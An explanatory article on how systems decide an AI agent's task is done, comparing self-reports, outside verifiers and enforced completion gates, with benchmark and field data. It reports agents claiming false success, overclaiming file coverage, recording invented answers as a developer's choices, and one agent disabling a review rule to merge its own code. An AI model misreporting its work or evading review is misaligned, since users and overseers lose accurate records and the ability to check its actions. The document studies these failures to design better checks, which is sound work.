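# Who decides that an AI agent's task is done: the agent's report, an outside check, or an enforced task record

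## Three places to decide that a task is done

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, taking a series of steps such as querying a database, editing files or booking a seat. The harness is the program that runs the model and supplies its prompts, tools and stopping rule. When it stops, the agent usually writes a self-report, a short statement that the task is complete or has failed. The self-report can differ from the environment state, which is the actual state of the system the agent acts on (a row in a payments table, a file, a booking). It can also differ from the task record, the stored status (open, done or failed) that other software and people rely on. Whoever builds an agent system therefore has to choose what changes a task record to "done".

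### One refund, three designs

An airline customer asks for a refund. The airline's agent replies that it has updated the reservation, with a "refund of $686 processed to your card", but the airline's database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses this example to introduce false success, in which the agent claims it completed the task but the environment state shows it did not. False success made up between 3% and 76% of failures in the paper's benchmark data, depending on the setting. If the agent had said it could not issue the refund, this would have been an honest failure, and a staff member could have handled the request.

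The simplest design accepts the agent's report that the task is done. The harness receives the closing message and sets the task record to "done", and the complaint leaves the queue. Nobody checks the payments table until the customer calls again. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) says that the agent frameworks that dominate current deployments work this way, with the agent's own output ending each step and later steps starting from that output.

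Another design adds a verifier, a program, model or person separate from the agent that decides whether the task was done. For the refund, a short program can check the payments table for $686 against that booking. Such a condition is called a predicate if a program can test it and someone set it before the task started. Here the program finds no such row, and what happens next depends on whoever receives that result. *Coati* (2026) describes a phone-app agent that sends rejected work back. Over three trials, its audit rejected 61 completion claims. The agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures. The share of false completions was 8.0% without the audit (9 of 112) and 5.4% with it (16 of 299), but these counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

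The remaining design takes the decision away from the agent altogether. A control plane, the software that assigns tasks and holds their records, marks a task "done" only after the verifier has passed it. This rule is called a completion gate. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) built one for a live data service in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*. An operator sets the predicate and a deadline before the agent receives the goal. A verifier outside the agent's session then reads the service state at fixed intervals, and its readings never enter the agent's context. The gate releases the completion report only if a reading satisfies the predicate by the deadline. If the verifier cannot read enough to decide, the gate stays shut, which engineers call failing closed. In the airline's case, the refund task would remain open, and the control plane would run the agent again or pass the case to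 a person.

A completion gate controls only whether a task is recorded as done. If the agent had refunded $6,860, the gate would have withheld "done", but the payment would already have gone out. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) notes that a rejection by any check that runs after execution can leave earlier refunds and cancellations in place. Preventing the payment requires a separate control on the action itself.

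### Running a check and enforcing one

The outside check and the completion gate are easy to confuse, because both involve a verifier. They fail in different ways.

A system can run a check and ignore the result. In an earlier trial of *Coati*, two of 116 completion audits timed out and the system reported the tasks as done anyway; its developers have since changed it to label such completions unverified. Sometimes there is good reason to ignore a check's result. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system with a gate and a second checker whose verdicts are not enforced. The second checker would have blocked 518 cases but was right about only two, so enforcing its verdicts would have stopped a great deal of sound work.

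A gate can also enforce a poor check. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the gates in their own catalogue of agent tasks and found 47 that a worker could satisfy without doing the work, all in code that had passed review and shipped. One common defect was a check that passes when what it should examine is missing. The airline's gate would have this defect if it checked for "no open refund request on this booking", since an agent could pass it by deleting the request.

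Sound evidence for the wrong claim does similar damage. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done." The tests were real, but the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked, so the person who asked for the change did not have it. *Loop Engineering* (2026) notes that a passing test, an accepted deployment request and a service health check support different claims, and none can replace another. For the refund, a reply of "request accepted" from the payment system is evidence that the agent asked for a refund, but not that the customer has received it.

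Any rule for closing tasks, including relying on the agent's self-report, can make two kinds of error. It can accept a task that was not done (a false pass), or it can reject or fail to accept a task that was done (a false alarm). *Coati* describes a false alarm in which an agent changed an app correctly, but the auditor rejected the work three times because no single screen showed all six of the items involved. The two errors need separate counts because a rule that accepts nothing has no false passes. *E-valuator* (2025) defines the false alarm rate as the probability of flagging a successful run as unsuccessful, and notes that verifier models' scores usually carry no guarantee about the errors that result from acting on them.

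### The argument for checking outside the agent

The argument rests on three premises.

1. The self-report is generated text. It comes out of the same process as the rest of the agent's output, and nothing ties its wording to the payments table.
2. The model can produce that text whether or not the action took effect.
3. The model may lack the evidence to know which of the two happened.

If all three hold, the agent's report alone cannot establish that the task was done. A decision that depends on the state of the environment must use some reading of that state.

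The first premise describes how the systems work. The false successes above are direct evidence for the second. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may cause overclaiming by rewarding the appearance of completion, because graders favour a convincing summary over work they cannot see. The study did not test this explanation, but the evidence of overclaiming does not depend on it.

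The third premise is true of many systems in which changes take time. A payment processor may accept a refund now and post it tomorrow, so an agent that checks immediately can't tell whether the refund succeeded. But missing evidence is only part of the problem. Orzechowski and colleagues found six false reports in which the agent had read the target, seen nothing there, and reported completion anyway. In robot tasks, *RUIBench* (2026) found that 82.1% of failed episodes with the agent Claude Code, and 70.9% with Codex, ended in a completion claim. A fresh judge, given only the final camera frames that the agents already had, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. This supports a second check but somewhat weakens the case for new evidence, because much of the benefit in that study came from asking a judge that had not done the work.

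### The case against

One serious reason not to check everything is that models are improving, and an agent that rarely fails will have few failures to misreport. The premises above would still be true of such an agent, but they would matter less.

Checks also cost money, on successful runs as well as failed ones. Orzechowski and colleagues' gate added 5% to 17% to model charges for the two models whose bills they could compare. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), which checks a coding agent's choice of steps, reports a total cost of 1.29 times the baseline even when it checks only in the final phase of the work.

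Verifiers also make mistakes, and rejecting a correct run can reopen a case that was already resolved. Zhang and colleagues tested a transcript judge, a language model that reads the record of the run but not the environment state. Their judge saw at most the last eight messages. In retail customer-service tasks, it rejected 61% of the invalid runs but also 17% of the correct ones. In a small pilot study of airline tasks, it rejected seven of 17 correct runs.

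Many tasks also have no end state that a program can test. A program can check that a refund was recorded in a database table, but whether a web page has become more attractive is a matter of opinion. In describing its work on harnesses for long-running coding, the AI developer Anthropic contrasts tasks "defined by subjective taste" with tasks that have verifiable correctness. It had to write grading criteria before its evaluator could judge the subjective tasks reliably. A gate on such a task enforces criteria that somebody chose, which may be worth doing but is a weaker guarantee than checking for a database record.

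These objections don't make the self-report reliable, but they do bear on whether checking it is worthwhile. That depends first on how informative the report is.

### How much a "done" report tells

The likelihood ratio of a "done" report is the chance that the agent reports "done" when the task is done, divided by the chance that it reports "done" when the task is not. If an agent reports "done" after 90% of its successes and 9% of its failures, the ratio is 10, and the report is informative. If the ratio is 1, the report should not change a reader's view of whether the task is done.

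Some agents have a ratio of 1. Two of the agent designs in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, always write "success" to the status field on completion, whatever the outcome, so Advani had to leave them out of the analysis. In one set of file-copying tasks that Orzechowski and colleagues ran, agents reported completion in 24 of the 33 trials that met the deadline and in 21 of the 23 that missed it, a ratio of about 0.8. These 56 trials are too few to conclude that a "done" report is a sign of failure, and a few of the copies that missed the deadline did arrive later, but the reports were close to useless for telling which trials had met the deadline.

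The ratio helps determine the share of "done" reports that are false, which is what matters for cost. The odds that a "done" report is true equal the odds that the agent succeeds multiplied by the ratio. An agent that succeeds four times in five has odds of 4 to 1. With a ratio of 1, one "done" report in five is false. With a ratio of 10, the odds become 40 to 1, and about one report in 41 is false. So an agent's reports can become safer to accept because it fails less or because it admits its failures more often.

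### When a check pays

Consider a single "done" report. Without a check, the expected loss is the chance that the report is false times the damage done. A check removes part of that loss, but the operator pays for it every time and also pays for each false alarm. The check is worth having when

q·r·L > c + (1−q)·a·F

The values below are invented, to show how the rule behaves.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
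|---|---|---|
| q | share of "done" reports that are false | 0.12, then 0.01 |
| r | share of the false reports that the check catches | 0.9 |
| L | loss from one missed false report | $50 |
| c | cost of one check | $0.50 |
| a | false-alarm rate, among tasks that were done | 0.05 |
| F | cost of one false alarm | $5 |

At q = 0.12, the check saves 0.12 × 0.9 × $50 = $5.40 per report. It costs $0.50 plus 0.88 × 0.05 × $5, or $0.72 in all, so the saving is more than seven times the cost. At q = 0.01, the check saves only $0.45 and costs about $0.75. The break-even point is near q = 0.017. To reach it, an agent that succeeds four times in five would need a likelihood ratio of about 15, compared with about 3 for an agent that succeeds 19 times in 20.

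Only catches that change what happens count toward r. If the system runs the check but closes the task whatever the result, r is effectively zero and the operator spends $0.50 for no benefit.

Measured values can replace some of the invented ones. The transcript judge that Zhang and colleagues tested cost less than one cent per run, and more than half the runs without it ended in a false completion. On their retail counts, the check pays for itself once a missed failure costs more than about two cents plus a fifth of the cost of a false alarm, which is a very low threshold. If a better agent brought q down to 5% while the judge kept its error rates, a missed failure would have to cost over five times as much as a false alarm for the check to pay for itself. The error rates would probably shift, because the judge ran on the same model as the agent. Still, it seems fairly clear that as agents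 improve, false alarms will become the largest part of the cost, and a low false alarm rate will matter more than a low price per run.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for upgrading checks in chains of agents that pass errors along. A stronger check is worth its extra cost only if the additional inherited errors it catches would have cost at least as much. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) shows that, for agents that act on stored information, running an imperfect verifier is a waste when a mistake would be costly enough. Even a pass would leave too much risk to proceed, so the better choice is to hold back. An airline might let a transcript judge sign off on a $20 voucher but still want a person to review a $2 million payment.

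Factories faced this problem long before AI agents existed. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes the quality engineer W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, which is the cost rule with a perfect check (r = 1, a = 0). Under this rule, a factory inspects every part if the defective share exceeds the cost of inspection divided by the cost of a defect found later, and otherwise inspects none. In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one. Testing would break even if 1% of circuits were defective, but the actual share was 0.015%. The company tested every circuit and lost almost the whole $0.30 each time.

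Deming's rule assumes that a later test of the finished product will expose any bad part, and that the defective share is stable. Agent systems often meet neither condition. There may be no later stage that compares the refund message with the payments table, and q can jump when the operator changes the model, the prompt or the mix of requests. Even in the factory, "no inspection" meant inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process had not drifted. An airline that stops checking every refund because q has fallen to 1% still has to check a sample against the payments table, because the self-reports will read much the same if q goes back to 12%.

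## False success in customer-service and personal-app benchmarks

Estimating q, the share of "done" reports that are false, requires many reports and a record of events that the agent's wording cannot affect. Benchmarks that score agents on the final state of a database provide both. Advani used two such benchmarks, tau2-bench and AppWorld.

### How the benchmarks establish what happened

tau2-bench simulates the customer-service desks of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent replies and calls tools that read or change the company's records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final state with the state that the task's specification calls for. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, whatever the agent told the customer. Advani took 9,876 scored runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard, by eight models including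 GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Of these runs, 8,146 had succeeded and 1,730 had failed.

The score shows that a run failed but not how the agent described it, so Advani sorted the failures by checking each closing message against two lists of text patterns. The first list matches claims of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been". The second matches phrases like "I cannot" and offers to transfer the customer to a person. A failure counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

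Pattern matching is crude, so Advani compared it with human labels on 200 failures, 100 from each of the two main classes. The two agreed in 91.5% of cases, and most of the 17 disagreements involved messages that mixed a claim with a hedge. The sample left out the ambiguous class, which makes up a fifth of all failures. If every ambiguous case were a false success, false successes would rise from 36% to 56% of failures.

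The two main classes, honest failure and false success, are also broader than they sound. An agent that stops to ask "shall I proceed?" counts as an honest failure, even though it hasn't said that it failed. And because the score covers the whole task, an agent that truthfully reports cancelling a booking can count as a false success if it cancelled the wrong one or skipped the customer's other request. The rates below therefore don't measure how often agents fabricate results, although an airline deciding whether to close the case has the same problem whether or not the agent made something up.

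AppWorld agents carry out tasks in personal apps for email, payments, music and shopping. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field, so their claims of success can be identified without text patterns. Unit tests then check the state of the apps. If the agent writes "success" but the run fails the tests, it is a false success. The runs Advani used came from four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder.

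### Hidden failures and true reports

False successes made up 45% of failures in tau2-bench's airline tasks, 47% in retail, and 3% in telecom. In AppWorld they made up 75.8%, but that figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes admit failure, and it excludes runs that stopped without writing a status.

These figures are all shares of failed runs. Someone reading a "done" report does not know whether the run failed, and wants to know how many such reports are true. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Advani's counts.

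| Setting | Runs that succeeded | False successes, as a share of failures | "Done" reports that are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 78% | 45% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Retail | 78% | 47% | 88% | 2.1 |
| Telecom | 89% | 3% | over 99% | about 30 |
| All tau2-bench | 82% | 36% | 93% | 2.8 |
| AppWorld, two designs, runs with a status | 24% | 76% | 29% | 1.3 |

For tau2-bench, the calculation assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success, because Advani sorted only the failures. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (36%) also claimed success, so a "done" report is about 2.8 times as likely after a success as after a failure. Without the report, the odds that a run succeeded are 8,146 to 1,730, or 4.7 to 1. Multiplying by this likelihood ratio of 2.8 gives about 13 to 1, so 93% of "done" reports are true. If only 80% of the successful runs claimed success, the ratio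 would fall to about 2.2 and 91% of the reports would still be true.

Agents can claim success in nearly half of their failed runs even when most of their "done" reports are true. Out of 1,000 retail runs, about 778 succeed and 222 fail. About 104 of the failures end with a claim of success, which brings the total to 882 "done" reports, 12% of them false. Most of the reports are true because the agents usually succeed. An operator could already have put the chance of success at 78% before reading a report, and a "done" report raises it only to 88%.

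In AppWorld, where the agents were weak, about 71% of the "done" reports were false. Agents using the two designs wrote "success" in 2,014 runs, and 1,425 of those runs failed the tests. AppWorld records every claim in a status field, so these counts don't rely on assumptions about what the agents reported. The likelihood ratio was 1.3, lower than in retail, but most of the difference in the share of false reports comes from the agents' success rate, which was 24% among runs that wrote a status.

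In tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2, around 30% to 35% for the two Claude models, 40% to 50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5, and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the same assumption as before, a "done" report has a likelihood ratio of nearly 8 if it comes from GPT-5.2 and 1.3 if it comes from Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The percentages of false successes pool the three domains, so if a model failed mostly in telecom, its reports would look more reliable than they are.

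Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the traces Advani read, the model inferred that the requested action should have worked, then reported that it had, without checking the records. This suggests that more reasoning is no substitute for reading the environment state, though results from one model don't show that reasoning makes reports worse.

Within AppWorld, false successes made up the largest share of failures on the easiest tasks, with 88% at the lowest of three difficulty levels and 70% at the highest. On easy tasks, runs that ended in false success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for honest failures. The rate also varied by app, from 65% for shopping on Amazon to 95% for Spotify. Advani's explanation is that an order either exists or does not, while an agent can more plausibly claim to have finished a task that is mostly reading. An operator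 who checks only the hard tasks would miss many false successes.

### Why transcript judges missed it

A company that can't easily read the environment state may use a transcript judge instead. Advani tested five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each judged about 300 tau2-bench runs under five prompts. One prompt asked only whether the agent had completed the task. The others removed the closing message, added a checklist, removed everything the agent had written to the customer, or told the judge to go through the run turn by turn.

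The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, scored 0.64. The same model scored 0.63 when given the task's specification, including the expected actions.

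Advani attributes this to judges rewarding confident closing language. On a 0-to-1 scale of task completion, three of the judges scored runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 higher, regardless of the outcome. The judges were also much more confident that a run had failed when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success.

The agent's closing message probably misled the judges in some cases, but the paper's own tests suggest that it doesn't explain all of their errors. Removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. When all of the agent's messages were removed, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, no model scored above 0.61. The judges apparently also had trouble working out from the tool results whether the agent had made the right changes.

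Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but the test cannot support that conclusion because it compared false successes with honest failures and included no successful runs. The agent had failed in every run, so a perfect judge of completion would have called them all unfinished and scored 0.5. The 0.95 that a text classifier reached on AppWorld has the same problem, because the agent's status field already separates the two groups.

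Some evidence suggests that a judge can do better with the right instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk, wrote a script that always handles its cases correctly, and then introduced one fault at a time, so that each faulty run could be compared with the correct run it came from. A small model that saw only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all of those faults and none of 100 correct runs.

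But the same step-by-step judge did badly on the kind of fault closest to false success. When Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the final reply, the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. Each fault was also a single edit to an otherwise perfect script, which should be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes. In Advani's test, judges told to go turn by turn scored between 0.46 and 0.59.

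None of Advani's five judges is a 2026 model, so the ceiling of 0.65 may not hold for current models. Judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. A smaller model that Mohammadi also told to check each step flagged all 100 correct runs.

### A cheap classifier as a filter

Advani's alternative was a conventional text classifier. It counts words and pairs of words in the run, gives rarer ones more weight, and learns from labelled examples which of them go with false success. It checks a run in about a millisecond, while a judge takes about four seconds. When the classifier flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false successes.

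At tau2-bench's overall rate, about 70 of every 1,000 "done" reports are false. The classifier flags 100 of the 1,000, of which 50 are false and 50 are true, and misses the other 20 false reports. An unflagged report is therefore false about 2% of the time, compared with 7% for all reports. Because half of its flags are wrong, the classifier can't close or reopen tasks by itself, but an operator can use the flags to decide which reports need a check that takes more work, such as a query to the payments table.

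The classifier outperforms the judges by less than Advani's comparison suggests. Advani reports that when each flagged a tenth of the runs, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the judge's figures imply that close to half of the runs in its test set were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's, so the judge could not have caught more than about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on the proportion of false successes. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on, and the judge's was 0.64.

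The 72% recall may be optimistic for new tasks. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in its training and test data, and 72% recall fits that AUROC better than one of 0.83. Moving the classifier between the airline and retail domains without retraining cut its AUROC to below 0.7, though a simpler version reached 0.83 with 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. Someone has to check the environment state to produce those labels, so the classifier reduces the number of direct checks but doesn't eliminate them.

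### What telecom suggests

The telecom tasks produced only 15 false successes in 442 failures. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to trust its report. In telecom, where the tasks include fixing devices, the simulated customer can check the state independently. If the agent says it has restored a connection, the customer may immediately reply that it is still down. Advani hypothesizes that this independent check suppresses false success.

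Ambiguous labels can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half of the airline figure. But telecom is the only domain of this kind in the data, and it differs from the others in more than who can see the state. Troubleshooting a phone is a different job from issuing a refund, and it may end more often in a transfer to a person, which counts as an honest failure.

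Even if the customer's view of the state is the cause, it might work by giving the agent evidence, which need not come from an independent party. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that work in computer-aided design software. Silent failures occurred in 22 of 156 runs when agents answered in a single attempt, and in 5 of 156 when they had to measure the design themselves before claiming it was finished. Rerunning the telecom tasks with the customer unable to see the state, and then with the agent required to read it, would test Advani's hypothesis directly.

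### When no failure is admitted

A small browser experiment had much worse results. Its author ran two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, 20 times each on each of four web tasks. After every run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the author had set beforehand and hidden from the agent. Of the 160 runs, 64 succeeded, 91 ended in false success and five ran out of steps before the agent reached a conclusion. The agents never correctly reported a failure. The author concluded that their reports carried no information about whether the work had been done.

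The arithmetic for those runs supports this, because every agent that reached a conclusion reported success, making the likelihood ratio 1. The author limits the claim to these tasks and conditions. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task often gave nearly identical results, so the experiment is closer to eight observations than to 160. For example, both models always passed the login task, and on a counting task they produced 38 false successes in 40 runs. When the author deliberately broke the login session partway through, Mistral Small reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs.

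The tau2-bench data show that agents' reports are not always uninformative. In that benchmark, 44% of failures ended with an admission or a hand-off, and a "done" report nearly tripled the odds that the task had succeeded. Even when a report's verdict is uninformative, its details can be useful. In earlier runs of the browser experiment, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes logged in correctly and then clicked the link that logged it out. One of its reports cited the visible "Login" link as evidence that it had logged in. A reader who knew the site could have told from that sentence that something was wrong.

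Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing in a larger study of websites that behaved misleadingly, *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*. They altered seven test websites but not the instructions or success conditions. In one type of change, the site returned a success message but saved nothing. Six browser agents, built on models from late 2025 and early 2026, each attempted up to 519 altered tasks. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. Four of the six declared 99% to 100% of their runs finished, so their declarations were almost useless as evidence. However, declaring a run finished is not always a claim of success, and the researchers had chosen changes that would cause trouble. When people attempted a sample of the same tasks, their first-try success rate fell by 10 percentage points,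 compared with an average of 23 for the agents.

### Newer models

The closest comparison for models released since mid-2026 comes from robotics. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot by writing code. Each agent could end its attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden verifier checked the physical outcome. Because the study recorded claims after both successes and failures, the likelihood ratio can be calculated without an assumption. The last two columns below are again calculated from the reported figures.

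| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | Failures claimed as successes | Success claims that are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | 55 of 75 | 3 of 20 | 95% | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, in the study's own harness | 37 of 75 | 13 of 38 | 73% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 34 of 75 | 11 of 41 | 73% | 3.3 |

Opus 5's ratios are close to the older models' average of 2.8 in tau2-bench. In 29 of its 79 failures, it hit a limit on tool calls or time before making any claim, so its false successes would probably have been more common if more attempts had got as far as a claim. It claimed success in nearly half of the failures where it made a claim. Astra seems to succeed more often and report its results more honestly, but three false successes are too few to say by how much, and the two models ran in different harnesses.

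Newer models have also misreported long, tedious work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested 12 models, including the Claude 5 family and GPT-5.6, on reviewing sets of files. A file counted as covered if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 68% of runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 53% of those incomplete runs the agent claimed full coverage, in 27% it did not mention the gap, and in 20% it admitted the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, while agents that covered every file missed 32%.

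These figures are not directly comparable with Advani's, because the study checked the reports against the record of the agent's actions and used tasks designed to be demanding. They suggest that candour in one kind of work does little to predict candour in another. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false success in tau2-bench, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model from the same company, admitted that its review was incomplete in only three of 59 cases. Opus 5 admitted it in 25 of 61.

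Reports of failure have been correct much more often than reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents built or improved other agents, the record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In the robot study, 40 of the 42 failure reports from Astra and Opus 5 were correct. In Advani's totals for AppWorld, every run in which the agent wrote "fail" had failed. An operator can therefore usually act on a report of failure without checking it and reserve checks for reports of success.

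## Completion reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks such as tau2-bench come with a program that scores the final state. Real coding sessions usually don't, so studies of them compare the agent's report with the trace, a log of what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received. Much of the field data comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), which gathered almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub repositories. Developers in these repositories had turned on Entire.io, a tool that logs command-line coding agents. They are early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so their sessions may not be typical.

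### How Transluce classified the sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 by the AI research lab Transluce, covers about 8,600 sessions. Just under 5,000 came from SWE-chat and the rest from the lab's own coding work. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for about 78% of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce scored for false reports, and the other models in its breakdown are also Claude models. The post doesn't break the sessions down by harness, but most of them probably ran in Claude Code. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Code in about four in five command-line sessions in a larger dataset that includes part of SWE-chat.

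Transluce measured two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete or better verified than the trace supports. Monitor evasion means weakening or skipping a review of the work without the user's permission.

Claude Opus 5 judged each trace against a written rubric for each behaviour. For overselling, it listed the agent's claims and looked for evidence for each. A claim counted as overselling if the trace contradicted it, or if the agent said it had verified something that it never tested or couldn't see. It did not count if the agent disclosed the gap in the same message, or if an accurate report would have required knowledge the agent lacked. The judge marked a case as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

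Another model, Claude Fable, drafted the rubrics from the researchers' short descriptions and annotated examples, and the researchers edited the drafts by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set of sessions they had labelled themselves. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe flag and decide whether it should stand, and revised the rubrics after reviewing the disagreements.

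Most of this effort went into the severe cases, and Transluce gives no error rate for the judge. The non-severe cases, which are the great majority, therefore have much less support. Tang and colleagues used a different model to extract problems from their sessions. They then ran a second pass to check each finding against its evidence, which removed 46% of the findings.

### Three kinds of false report

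Agents sometimes claim to have verified something they never checked. In one session, a developer complained that a new "Memories" link was missing from a dashboard. The agent deployed the missing code and tested parts of the service, but when it requested the dashboard, the site redirected it to the sign-in page. Its summary still listed the link under "Verified working". The link may well have been there, since the agent had written it into the page and the deployment had succeeded. The rubric treats this case as borderline rather than severe.

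Agents also leave errors out of their summaries. In the rubric's example, an agent reports that all endpoints (addresses where a service answers requests) are working when one of them has timed out. To be accurate, the agent only had to say that the endpoint timed out and that it hadn't found the cause.

In other cases, the trace shows that the agent never did the work it claimed. One developer started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask about design choices and save the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back with an empty reply. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the developer's. It then saved these choices to a file and committed it to the project. The developer later asked why nobody had asked them anything. This case counts as severe under the rubric, even though the developer noticed and the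 file did little damage.

Checking the environment state would work better on some of these examples than on others. A program could sign in and confirm whether the link is there, and a program that calls every endpoint would expose the timeout. But the invented decisions were in a complete, properly saved file, so a completion gate that tested only for the file would have passed the task. To catch the problem, a check would have to compare the file with the question tool's log.

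### What the rates establish

| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Severe, SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions | Severe, Transluce's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The rates differ by a factor of six or more between the two sets of sessions, so neither is a general rate for coding agents. Differences between models are even harder to interpret, because the samples are small and developers used the models for different work. Overselling ranged from 17% of 46 sessions for Opus 4.7 to 62% of 37 sessions for Haiku 4.5.

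In one severe case of monitor evasion, an agent removed the rule requiring a review before code could enter the main branch, merged its own change, and then restored the rule. A completion gate provides little protection if the agent has permission to switch it off. Almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules for an agent to break.

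A model that reads a trace can check whether the trace supports a claim, but usually not whether the task was done. An unsupported claim may still be true, as with the "Memories" link, and tests that miss a bug can support a false one. Transluce also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, and often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered without the full codebase.

The 34.7% includes every session in which the agent made at least one misleading claim, even if the claim was about a side issue or the agent corrected it later. It is therefore also not an estimate of q, the share of "done" reports that are false. Estimating q would require rebuilding a sample of the projects as they stood when the agent reported "done" and testing them.

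*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports, each from a different session in the same SWE-chat collection. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. This is similar to Transluce's figure, but the two measure different things. A session usually contains several reports, so the share of whole sessions with such a claim should be higher than 37%. The definitions also differ. Transluce counts a claim of verification if the trace contains no sign of the test, while the researchers did not treat a missing test as enough by itself to count a claim, and left a claim unresolved if the records were inconclusive.

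The same study gives some reason to trust current models with this kind of reading. Its detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, scored 93% against human labels on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false flags. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers only asked it to find unfaithful claims, so the instructions matter a good deal. The people who wrote the labels also read traces, so the score doesn't measure how well the detector catches claims that the trace wrongly supports.

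Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers complained about. They found 16,118 such episodes in 20,574 sessions, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes. That is about 3,600 episodes, so at most 18% of sessions had one. Misreporting's share of episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but episodes of all kinds became less frequent, so the growth doesn't show that agents became less honest. The growth was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions alone, so some of it may reflect the move to command-line agents, where misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints.

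Developers often check the agent's claims themselves. In the human-labelled study, one agent said it had fixed a database so that its tables would exist when other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new code ran, but it discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Across 286 cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, resolving it took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of agent time, not counting the developer's own reading and testing time. These figures give a rough idea of the loss when someone catches a false report quickly, but they don't cover reports that nobody catches.

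### When the summary is wrong

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary (compaction), and the agent continues from the summary. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code where the summary recorded output from an interrupted command as a confirmed result.

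1. On July 11, 2026, an agent running on Opus 4.7 started a script that was supposed to send a series of queries to an outside service and save the results to a file.
2. The first two queries, A1 and A2, succeeded, and their results appeared in the terminal.
3. A time limit killed the script before it could save them. The script's exit code, 143, showed that it had not finished normally.
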